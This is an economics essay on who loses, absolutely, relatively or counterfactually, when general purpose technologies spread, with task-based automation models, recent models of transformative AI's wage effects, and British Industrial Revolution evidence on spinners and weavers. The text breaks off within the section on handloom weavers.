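# Absolute and Relative Losers from Past General Purpose Technologies, and What They Imply for Resistance to Transformative AI

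## What counts as losing from a new technology?

A general purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) uses the term for the few technologies that seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. These technologies raised average income in the long run, but incomes rose faster for some people than for others, and some people ended up poorer than they started.

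How many people ended up poorer after past technologies spread, and whether they fought back, bears on what to expect from artificial intelligence (AI). Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), complained that most readers pictured something far too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

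In the broad sense, transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This comparison is still vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that nobody has spelled out what it would mean for particular advances in AI to cause a change on that scale. Economists have since tried a numerical definition. The one Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) is, as the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, a rise of at least three to five times the historical average in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The broad sense is enough for most purposes. Neither definition includes any assumption about who gains.

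Most of the evidence on who gains concerns wages. The real wage is the wage adjusted for changes in the prices of what workers buy. If a weaver's pay rises by 10% while the prices of bread, rent and cloth rise by 20%, the real wage falls to 1.10 divided by 1.20, or about 92% of its old level, so the weaver can buy about 8% less.

Welfare is broader than wages and covers a person's overall well-being, including hours, safety, security and control over their own work. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, quote the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who thought that workers facing new machines in the Industrial Revolution were defending a way of life that included "non-monetary factors such as freedom and dignity, as well as wages". Wages and welfare can move in opposite directions. When factories replaced work at home, according to Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The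 Past and Future of Work*, workers usually got higher and steadier pay but accepted an employer's control, longer hours, and more dangerous and exhausting work. Old records cover wages far more often than dignity, so researchers usually have to use the real wage as a proxy for welfare, and their choice of price index and of which people to follow can change who counts as a loser.

### Losing compared with what?

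An absolute loser is a person or group whose real welfare falls below its earlier level. A relative loser gains less than others, whether or not its welfare falls. A counterfactual loser is worse off than it would have been without the technology, even if it is better off than before.

A group can easily count as a loser by one of these definitions and not by another, as an invented example shows. A small country adopts a machine that copies documents. The country has three equally sized groups of workers, and the table gives their weekly real wages before the machine arrives, twenty years later, and twenty years later if nobody had invented it.

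| Group | Before | After, with the machine | After, without the machine | Change from own past | Compared with average growth (13%) | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyists | 120 | 114 | 108 | −5% | behind | +6% |
| Porters | 100 | 110 | 115 | +10% | behind | −4% |
| Machinists | 90 | 126 | 99 | +40% | ahead | +27% |

The copyists are absolute losers, but the machine helped them. Their trade was in trouble anyway (say the government had cut its paperwork), and the machine made offices richer, so they hired some of the copyists as checkers. The machine hurt the porters, even though they earn 10% more than they used to. Their wages rose because the whole country grew, but the machine did away with many of the bundles they carried, and without it they would be earning 15% more than they used to. The country's mean wage is about 9% higher than it would have been without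 the machine, but neither group's outcome can be seen from that average.

The porters have also suffered a status loss, which is a fall in a group's rank relative to others, in income or esteem. Their pay went up, but they used to earn more than the machinists and now earn less than anyone else.

Economists rarely report all three comparisons for one group. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2022) comes close. American men who did not finish high school earn 15% less in real terms than such men did in 1980, so they are absolute losers compared with the past. Workers with postgraduate degrees gained over the same decades, so these men are relative losers as well. In the paper's model of the whole economy, automation had lowered these men's real wage by 2016 to 8.8% below what it would otherwise have been. If the model is right, automation explains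 a good part of the fall since 1980, but not all of it.

The counterfactual figure has to come from a model because nobody can observe what wages would have been without the technology. Researchers can compare groups that a technology hit hard with groups it barely touched, but this measures only a relative loss. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares 500 groups of American workers and finds that a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 saw its wage fall by 12% relative to other groups. Suppose that cheaper production had also raised every group's wage by 15%. The group would then be about 1% better off, since 0.88 times 1.15 is 1.01. If the common gain had been 5%, the group would be about 8% worse off. The comparison gives 12% either way, because it leaves out any gain that all groups share. Economists call this the "missing intercept"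 problem, and *General equilibrium effects in space*, by Rodrigo Adão and his co-authors, describes the same problem in comparisons between regions. Much of the modern evidence on technology and wages is relative in this way, so it cannot show on its own how much a group's living standards fell, or whether they fell at all.

A relative loss can sometimes set an upper limit on the absolute loss. If workers in a shrinking occupation would otherwise have fared the same as similar workers elsewhere, the gap between the two groups equals the decline's effect on the first group minus its effect on the second. The first group's absolute loss is therefore no larger than the gap, as long as the second group gained or broke even. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) make this argument about Sweden in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*. The argument fails if displaced workers move into other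 jobs and push wages down there, though Edin and colleagues expect that effect to be modest.

### Whose wage?

Counting vanished jobs is a poor way to count the losers from a new technology, and the Swedish study is the best evidence of this. Edin and colleagues tracked, until 2013, the earnings of workers who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Those who started in occupations whose employment later shrank by at least a quarter earned only 2 to 5% less over the whole period than similar workers in other occupations. The study measured the shrinkage in American data to avoid confusing changes in Swedish wages with changes in Swedish job counts. An occupation can shrink because older workers retire, employers stop hiring and mid-career workers move to other occupations, as many of these Swedes did.

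Over the same years the median Swedish real wage grew by around 1.8% a year, or nearly two-thirds over 28 years, and mean wages rose in every group that Edin and colleagues formed by age, sex and education. The typical worker in a declining occupation was therefore a relative loser and at most a small counterfactual loser, and was very probably better off than in 1985. Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more, between 8 and 11%. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, but Edin and colleagues found similarly modest, if noisier, losses in the United States.

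Counting jobs by occupation can also understate losses. Schneider and Vipond report that when British bootmaking mechanized, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and 142,000 new ones appeared, so an occupational count would show almost no change. But the new jobs went to later entrants rather than to incumbent workers, meaning the people already in the trade when the machines came.

Job counts by place can mislead in the same way. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, studied American districts that faced heavy competition from Chinese imports after 2000. After 2010 those districts more than recovered the jobs they had lost, but the workers who had held the factory jobs did not, on average, recover. Many stopped working or took lower-paid work, and the new jobs in local services went largely to people entering employment for the first time. This shock came from trade, so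 its size does not show how large the effects of a new technology would be, but job counts by town would miss workers' losses from a technology for the same reason.

Surveys cover education groups for decades, but the membership of these groups changes. The men without a high-school degree in 2016 are mostly not the men without one in 1980, so a fall in the group's average pay does not prove that any particular man's pay fell. Birth cohorts keep the same people together, but wages normally rise with experience, so a cohort's pay can rise for thirty years even if it earns less at every age than its parents did. Tracking individuals answers the question most directly, where tax or census records allow it, but some people become poorer in any decade through illness or bad luck, whether or not a new technology has arrived.

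No single unit of analysis suits every purpose, but two rules help with all of them. Researchers should define a group by what its members did before the technology arrived, never by how they fared afterwards, because otherwise the losers will have lost by definition. They should also count people who stopped earning altogether, because average wages exclude them and can even rise when the worst-paid workers lose their jobs.

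### How large, and for how long?

Küsters and Schneider examined a century of writing on technological unemployment, the loss of work caused by new technology, and found that economists rarely say what scale or duration they mean. If workers in one trade lost their jobs and later found others, one economist can take this as evidence of technological unemployment and another as evidence against it. Küsters and Schneider suggest labels such as "individual", "occupational" and "aggregate", and "permanent" or "impermanent", but attach no numbers to them.

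Counting cases requires thresholds, and any thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary. A workable rule is to call a group large if it made up at least 5% of the workforce or population when the technology arrived, and its loss lasting if its real welfare stayed below the earlier level for ten years or more.

Hand spinning easily meets the 5% threshold, since it employed up to 20% of women and children in Britain in the late eighteenth century, according to Schneider and Vipond. The 150,000 jobs lost in bootmaking fall below it, at little more than 1% of a British workforce of over ten million, though the loss was hard for the bootmakers. In the United States today, the threshold is about 8.5 million workers. Manning and Aguirre estimate that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, combine high exposure to AI with little capacity to adapt (cited in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson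 and Korinek's introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 2025). That group would fall just short. A result that depends on the difference between 4% and 5% deserves little weight, and several small trades that one machine ruins together should count as one group.

A ten-year window covers about a quarter of a working life. It is also longer than most recessions, which exaggerate the harm. In Sweden, workers in declining occupations had larger yearly losses during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. A window that ends too early can make an eventual gain look like a loss. The American districts that Autor and colleagues studied would look like lasting losers if the data ended in 2010.

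The tests of size and duration show only whether a large group became poorer. Blaming the technology also requires evidence that the group would have done better without it. The copyists in the table pass the duration test, but there are no grounds for blaming the machine for their losses.

### Why the difference might matter for politics

Resistance here means collective action to stop, slow, tax or restrict a technology, from riots to votes and laws. Hostile opinion alone does not count. Who is likely to resist depends on which comparison moves people. If people resist when their own living standard falls, the copyists will resist even though the machine helped them, and the porters will not. If people resist when they fall behind others, both groups will. If people resisted only when the machine left them worse off than they would have been without it, only the porters would resist, but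 they cannot observe what their wages would have been.

Uneven gains always produce relative losers, so if falling behind is enough to provoke people, even a transformative AI boom that made nearly everyone richer would meet resistance. If people resist only when they become poorer, a forecast of resistance depends on how often large groups become poorer, and for how long. People can also resist before they lose anything. Schneider and Vipond describe resistance as a rational response for workers whose earnings a machine threatens. These workers are comparing their current wage with the one they expect, and wage series don't include expected wages.

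## How can a technology that raises output make some people poorer?

For a long time, the standard economic model of technology and wages implied that technical progress always raises all wages, so there could be no absolute losers. The model divides workers into skilled and unskilled, assumes they do different kinds of work, and treats new technology as making one or both groups more productive. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call it the canonical model, and economists usually call the process it describes skill-biased technological change.

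Unskilled workers gain because their work complements skilled work. If computers make engineers more productive, an hour of a factory hand's work is combined with more engineering and becomes more valuable. But if the numbers of workers stay fixed, the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay still rises by (σ − 1)/σ times the rise in skilled workers' relative productivity, where σ measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. A well-known American estimate of σ is 1.4. At that value, if skilled workers earn half of all income and become 10% more productive, their wage rises by about 6.4% and the unskilled wage by about 3.6%, so unskilled workers lose only relative to skilled workers.

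The real wages of less-educated American men fell for decades, which the canonical model can reproduce only if technology got worse and made unskilled workers less productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) describe a second problem in *Unpacking Skill Bias*. The model can explain the rise in graduates' relative pay between 1963 and 1987 only if skilled workers' productivity grew by 11.3% a year. That would have raised total factor productivity by at least 1.9% a year, but it grew by 1.2%.

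### Machines that take over tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which production consists of many tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning and weaving the fibres, dyeing the cloth and selling the shirt. Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Automation happens when a machine becomes the cheapest way to do a task that people used to do.

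This affects wages in two ways. The workers who did the task lose part of their work, and the share they lose is their task displacement. But production is now cheaper, so output grows and firms want more of every task that people still do. This rise in demand for all labour is the productivity effect. If displaced workers cannot move into other groups' jobs, and the mix of industries stays the same, a group's real wage changes as follows:

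**d ln w = (1/λ)(d ln y − d ln Γ)**

Here d ln w is the proportional change in the group's real wage, d ln y is the proportional growth of output, and d ln Γ is the share of its tasks that the group loses to machines. The number λ measures how easily buyers can substitute one task for another. Because the group's workers still need jobs, their wage has to adjust until employers want to hire all of them. A 1% wage cut raises the hours that employers want by λ%, so if λ is 0.5, it takes a 2% cut to make up for a 1% fall in demand.

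The bracket alone determines whether a group's wage rises or falls, and λ determines by how much. The wage falls in absolute terms if the percentage of the group's tasks that machines take over is larger than the percentage growth in output.

If λ is 0.5 and output grows by 21%, which is about the growth due to American automation between 1980 and 2016 in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, then the wages of a group that loses 15% of its tasks change by 2 × (21 − 15) = 12%. The wages of a group that loses 25% of its tasks change by 2 × (21 − 25) = −8%. These figures are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size, and the equation is exact only for small changes.

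Output growth also depends on how much work machines take over, so a group's loss has to be compared with everyone else's. When machines cut the cost of every automated task by the same proportion π, the model's equations reduce to

**d ln y = (average task displacement) × (1 + λπ)**

where the average weights each group by its total pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo set π at 30%, in line with estimates for industrial robots. With λ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1.15, so a group becomes poorer if its displacement is more than 15% above the average. In the example, output growth of 21% implies average displacement of about 18%, and the average wage rises by 30% of that, or about 5.5%.

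This is why the size of the productivity gain matters so much. If machines cut costs by 60%, a group would lose only if its displacement reached 1.3 times the average. If they barely cut costs, every group with above-average displacement would lose. Economists use the term "so-so" automation for machines that replace workers but make production only slightly cheaper.

The average wage always rises in this model, because firms can buy as many machines as they like at a constant price. If machines became more expensive as firms bought more of them, the owners of capital would keep part of the gain, and even the average wage could fall.

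### What happens when displaced workers change jobs

In practice, displaced workers look for other work, and their competition pushes down wages there, which is called the ripple effect. Suppose a country's workforce consists of clerks and shop assistants, and the two groups have equal total earnings. Software takes over a quarter of the clerks' tasks and none of the shop assistants', and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%. Average displacement is 12.5%, so output grows by about 14%. The table shows the wage changes, again with λ = 0.5.

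| | Clerks | Shop assistants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change jobs | −21% | +29% | +4% |
| Some clerks move, and the gap halves | −9% | +16% | +4% |
| Anyone can do either job | +4% | +4% | +4% |

The average stays the same because, to a first approximation, the productivity gain does not change when workers move. Their moving spreads the loss across more people, and if moving is easy enough, nobody becomes poorer. The shop assistants still gain, but less than if the clerks had stayed put.

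With more than two groups, ripple effects can also create absolute losers, because a group's wage depends on the displacement of its closest competitors as well as its own. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe these effects with the propagation matrix, a table of weights for how strongly each group competes with every other. In their American estimates, Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a high-school degree went from a 2.6% gain to a 3.3% loss once the model included competition between groups. White men aged 26 to 35 with only a high-school degree would have lost 13.3% if nobody could change jobs, but lost 5.5% once they could compete for other groups' work.

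### New tasks, better tools and bargaining power

Technologies also create work. Programming, most engineering in manufacturing and most back-office work did not exist in the first half of the twentieth century. When a group can do a new task, its share of tasks grows and its wage rises, the reverse of displacement. Among the 500 American groups that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, 10% more new tasks was associated with an 8.5% rise in a group's relative wage and 26% more hours worked per person. But the new tasks need not go to the people who lost the old ones. Across American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks were associated with lower relative demand for graduates between 1947 and 1987, but with higher relative demand after 1987. The later tasks therefore probably did little for the less-educated workers whom machines were displacing.

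A technology can make workers poorer even without taking any of their tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. If customers buy little more drilling when its price falls, the extra output mostly pushes the price down. Suppose a group earns 5% of all wages and becomes 10% more productive, with λ at 0.5 and nobody able to change jobs. Output grows by 0.5%, and the group's wage falls by about 9%. So AI tools that "augment" workers need not raise their pay.

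All these results assume that employers compete for workers and pay them what an extra worker adds to output. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that workers who cannot bargain may get little of the gain even when a technology raises the value of their work. A technology that makes workers easier to monitor can also weaken their bargaining position. Their main case is early industrial Britain, where fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The argument is plausible, but the case is a weak test of it. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, but the power loom could have caused much of that fall even if the weavers had had strong unions.

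### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo was the first major economist to see that a technology that raises output can make some people poorer. He had earlier taken the other side, telling the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the early success of spinning machines had encouraged this view, because cheap yarn greatly expanded handloom weaving, which employed many former spinners. Then the power loom spread and the weavers' protests grew. In 1821 Ricardo set out his changed view in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of his main book.

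In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. The workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessaries a year, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages, so he can employ less than half as many people as before. His profit is still £2,000, so he is no worse off.

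In this example workers lose because total output falls, from £15,000 to £7,500. Ricardo thought that if the machine raised output enough to prevent this fall, every class would gain. A shorter example in the same chapter is closer to the task model. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he could grow a larger crop by feeding horses with the food that now supports fifty of the men. Output may rise, but there is less work for the men. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

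Ricardo did not want to discourage machines, though. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he argued that real inventions came gradually and were mostly funded by new savings rather than money already paying wages. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more and eventually hire more people, and a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad. So he left open how long the harm would last. In an 1821 letter, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machines could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labour.

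### When would AI lower wages absolutely?

Economists working on AI in 2026 disagree about how close it comes to Ricardo's extreme case. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it lowers the wage only if firms can swap AI for labour very easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1/α. In models of this form, α is usually the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, roughly a third, which would put the threshold near 3, above existing estimates. However, those estimates describe past technology, and a transformative AI that could do most jobs would presumably be a much closer substitute for workers.

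Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are also optimistic about the average wage. The wage equals labour's share of output times output per worker, so automation can reduce the share and still raise the wage if output per worker grows enough. They estimate that a falling labour share would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries they study, and that it accounts for about 16% of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. These estimates deserve caution because, in the simplest version of their model, the labour share that maximizes wages is one divided by the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars therefore changes that share. Autor and Kausik also accept that wages may fall in some sectors, and that a fall in the labour share would lower wages if it happened because firms gained market power.

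Because an average can hide the losers, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups: those AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders; those who help build AI; and those who do neither, such as nurses. Each worker in the first group is a perfect substitute for a unit of AI, so the wage equals the price of AI and falls as AI gets cheaper. The third group's wage grows in line with output, and the AI builders' wage grows faster.

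The losses can be large even when the economy is growing. With the equal shares that Jackson and Kanik use in their charts, their formulas imply that replaceable workers' wages fall by 45% during the transition, while output rises by 10%. Wages then recover only because these workers also help to produce AI, and they return to their old level when AI is about ten times as productive as when firms first adopted it. If only the other specialists could build AI, replaceable workers' wages would keep falling. Retraining helps the people who move into AI work but does not narrow the wage gap for those who stay behind. Since total output rises, a tax on the AI builders could compensate the losers in full. These results assume that AI is a perfect substitute for the workers it replaces, which is a strong assumption for whole occupations, though less so for single tasks.

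Falling wages might slow automation, because replacing a worker with a machine saves less money when the worker is paid less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) accounts for this effect and finds that firms still automate too much. The effect does little for workers in any case, since it works only by making them poorer. If wages fell almost to the cost of AI, people would keep their jobs, but at that wage.

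Slow-acting effects could also make workers relative losers without making them poorer. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves at a task as the economy produces more data about it. When tasks complement each other, the work that people still do becomes more valuable at first, so the economy does more of it. That generates the data AI needs to learn this work too. In the long run, wages stop growing while output continues to rise.

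## Did mechanization make British workers poorer?

Britain mechanized first, so the experience of its workers is the usual test of whether a new technology can leave people worse off. Machines took over cotton spinning from the 1770s and weaving in the following decades. The average British worker almost certainly did not become poorer between 1770 and 1850, although the gains before about 1830 were so slow that many people would hardly have noticed them. At least two groups of textile workers did become poorer. One was the handloom weavers, who are well known. The other was the hand spinners, who were about three times as numerous but whom most economic historians ignored until recently.

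### Reconstructing the average wage

No government office regularly collected wage data in 1800. Historians gather money wages from the account books of farms, estates, builders and mills, average them, weighted by the number of workers in each occupation, and divide the result by a cost-of-living index. Each step leaves room for dispute. Food prices swung so sharply during the wars with France (1793 to 1815) that ending a series in a bad harvest year can erase a decade's gains.

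Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) contains the best-known pessimistic estimate. After adjusting workers' earnings for unemployment, the number of their dependants and the drawbacks of city life, Feinstein concluded that the average working-class family's living standard rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Gregory Clark is the leading optimist. His *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) found no trend in building workers' real wages before 1800, but much faster growth afterwards than Feinstein found, largely because Clark used a different price index. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), the economic historian Robert Allen reviewed the components of both indices, kept only those of Clark's changes he considered improvements, and ended up with an index much closer to Feinstein's.

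Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object instead to the common practice of estimating annual income as a day's wage times 250 working days, whatever the century. They collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and added the value of their board and lodging. They assume that day labourers earned as much per year as these men, since otherwise workers would have switched from one kind of contract to the other. On that assumption, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so estimates based on 250 days understate incomes in the later period.

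This raises measured income, but part of the increase is pay for extra work. A labourer who goes from 250 to 300 days at the same daily wage earns 20% more and has 50 fewer days off.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sets the main estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Rise in average real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen (Feinstein's wages, revised prices) | 18% |
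| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. The choice matters less for the question of absolute loss than the table suggests, because every estimate shows a gain. The estimates differ partly in when the gain began. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, economy-wide real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures and until the middle or late 1820s on Feinstein's and Allen's. There is wide agreement that real wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

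### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that English industrialists were growing rich while most wage earners lived in misery. Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. In the figures Allen used, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

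Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. The new inventions raised the demand for factories, machines and city housing. Because capital and labour were poor substitutes, the owners of scarce capital earned high profits. They saved part of these profits, and by the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up, so wages began to rise with output. Population growth made the shortage worse. When Allen simulates the economy without population growth, wages hardly lag behind output.

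Other historians have blamed the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars or the Corn Laws (the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846). Allen's model leaves these out, and he takes its good fit as a sign that they were incidental. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the model's parameters partly to match the shift from wages to profits that he wanted to explain.

Crafts had better data on national output and disputes the size of the pause. He calculates that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. He also points out that there are two ways to adjust wages for prices. Dividing them by the cost of living measures what workers could buy. To see whether workers kept their share of what the country produced, though, one has to divide wages by the price of everything the country produced. This table gives his estimates, with 1770 set at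 100:

| Year | Output per worker | Wages adjusted for the cost of living | Wages adjusted for the price of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

The wages in the two columns diverge because British factories exported a lot of cotton cloth, whose price was falling fast, while workers spent most of their money on other things.

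Between 1800 and 1840, wages adjusted for the price of output rose by 34% and output per worker rose by 26%, so labour's share of national income rose from 55.8% to about 59% (55.8% × 1.34 / 1.26). Wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 16%, and using them instead makes the share appear to fall to about 51%. Allen had no annual price series for output in 2009, so he had to use the second method and estimated a share of 49% in 1840.

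Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor example of machines shifting income from workers to owners. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but land rents fell from 22% to 8.5%, so on his figures capital owners gained mostly at the expense of landowners. The economy also mechanized slowly. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, and steam power added just 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. On this view, wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly.

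Crafts is right that this undermines the comparison with a technology that raises output quickly but leaves workers with little of the gain. It does not change what workers could afford, though. In his own figures, wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by less than 5% from 1790 to 1830.

Without new technology, the average worker would probably have done worse. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the pre-industrial economy could have absorbed without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by 12%. The estimate assumes that the population would have grown as fast without the new industries, and it includes the effects of all technical progress, such as better farming, not just machines. Even so, the average worker before 1840 looks like a relative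 loser who was better off than before, and probably better off than without the technology.

### Heights and deaths

Wages don't measure illness or early death, so historians also use other evidence. Adult height depends partly on how well people ate and how often they were ill as children, so falling heights suggest that children's diet or health got worse. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military recruits' records in *Height, Health and History* (1990) and found that British men's average height rose among those born in the late eighteenth century and fell among those born in the second quarter of the nineteenth. John Komlos interpreted similar records differently and dated the decline from the 1760s or 1770s.

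The recruits may not represent the population. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argue that the army attracted men with poor prospects elsewhere. If civilian wages rose, taller and healthier men would have stayed out of the army, and the average recruit would have become shorter even if childhood conditions had not worsened. The height data are therefore some evidence against the optimists' account, but far from conclusive.

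Urban deaths are stronger evidence of harm. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 30 in the 1830s and 1840s, while the national figure stayed near 40. Industrial towns grew much faster than their drains and water supplies. Bradford's population rose from 29,000 to 77,000 in a few decades, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite a part of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

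People in these cities did suffer an absolute loss that lasted about two decades. Mechanization contributed indirectly, by drawing people into factory towns, but the towns' failure to build sewers caused many of the deaths, and population growth would have crowded the towns to some extent anyway. Many residents had moved there from healthier countryside for better pay, so they may have gained income while losing years of life.

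### Hand spinners

Most wage series follow people in regular paid jobs, most of whom were men. Before mechanization, hand spinning was irregular work done by women and children, who drew out wool, flax or cotton fibres and twisted them into yarn on a spinning wheel at home. They were usually paid by the pound and fitted spinning around other work such as the harvest.

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, workers on powered machines could do it in 300. Hand spinners could not compete on cost, and factories took over the spinning of cotton first, and later wool and flax.

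In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, which summarizes his 2026 article on these women, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. The historian Craig Muldrew had earlier estimated about 10% for England. By either estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside agriculture. The new spinning factories provided few replacement jobs. In 1851 they employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys.

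Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could find. The most important are Arthur Young's reports of his tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797, and the replies that parishes sent to the Poor Law Commission of 1834.

Young reported spinning in more than half of the places he described, and women could usually find work. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied in 1834, 14% had no work for women, another 34% had little or irregular work, and 19%, including some of the same parishes, had only seasonal work. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's reports and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, women spun in more than 40% of these places, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By 1834, none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work, and more than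 a fifth had only seasonal work.

This is good evidence that women lost work, but weaker evidence of how many did and why. Only about a tenth of parishes in England and Wales replied, mostly through clergymen and local officials answering questions about the cost of poor relief. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the loss to machines alone. Eden found only a handful of places with little or seasonal work in 1797, when spinning machines had been in use for more than twenty years. By 1834, farming had been in difficulty since the end of the wars in 1815, and men in many rural parishes were short of work too.

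Comparing the same places in 1770 and 1834 cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of the farming slump. Schneider replies that several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked, and that hand spinning disappeared completely, which a farming slump cannot explain. The late date probably reflects the slower mechanization of wool, the main fibre that women spun outside the cotton districts.

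Other historians have suggested that women chose to leave paid work because they preferred housework or leisure as their husbands' earnings rose. That is hard to reconcile with the 1834 replies, since parish officials would hardly have reported a shortage of jobs for women if women had not wanted them. It also fits poorly with the evidence on wages. Many farm labourers were married to spinners, and Acemoglu and Johnson find that farm wages only roughly kept up with prices.

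Nobody has a series of spinners' incomes, so how much they lost is uncertain. Muldrew thought that spinning often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income, but Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, argue that he overestimated the pay. Several of his figures came from pamphlets by people with an interest in promoting a branch of the wool trade. Humphries and Schneider used business accounts, poor-law records and spinners' own statements, and found that wages were low and had not risen much before the machines arrived.

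If they are right, the spinners lost less money than Muldrew's figures imply, and their earnings fell from an ordinary low level rather than from a boom. Even a low wage could matter a great deal to a labourer's family. A family that had earned a fifth of its income from spinning and replaced half of that with other work would have ended up 10% poorer if the husband's real wage stayed the same. Some families lost income again when threshing machines took away much of the men's winter work, which provoked the Swing riots of the early 1830s.

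The loss persisted into later generations. Most of the women whom the parishes described in 1834 had never been established spinners, since a woman who was 30 in 1770 would have been 94 by then. They were the daughters and granddaughters of spinners, and they had fewer ways to earn money than women in the same villages once had. How much the established spinners lost depended on where they lived. In the cotton districts, many moved into handloom weaving, which was then booming. In the villages that spun wool for distant manufacturers, there was often no other work to move into. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who rode through the Cotswolds in the 1820s, blamed machinery for the decay of villages that had once spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney.

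Hand spinners are therefore the clearest large group of absolute losers in the British evidence. They made up 8% of the population, and work for women was still scarce in much of the country in the 1830s. They were almost certainly counterfactual losers too, since hand spinning would not have disappeared without the machines.

### Handloom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn raised the demand for weavers. In 1768, a weaver in Manchester earned about as much as a building labourer. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) tracks weavers' later earnings using contemporary reports of their pay and his own estimates. For the estimates, he subtracted the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income from the price of a standard piece of cotton cloth. He then multiplied the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could make in a week. Both methods show earnings surging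 from the late 1790s. At the height of this "golden age", weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers.

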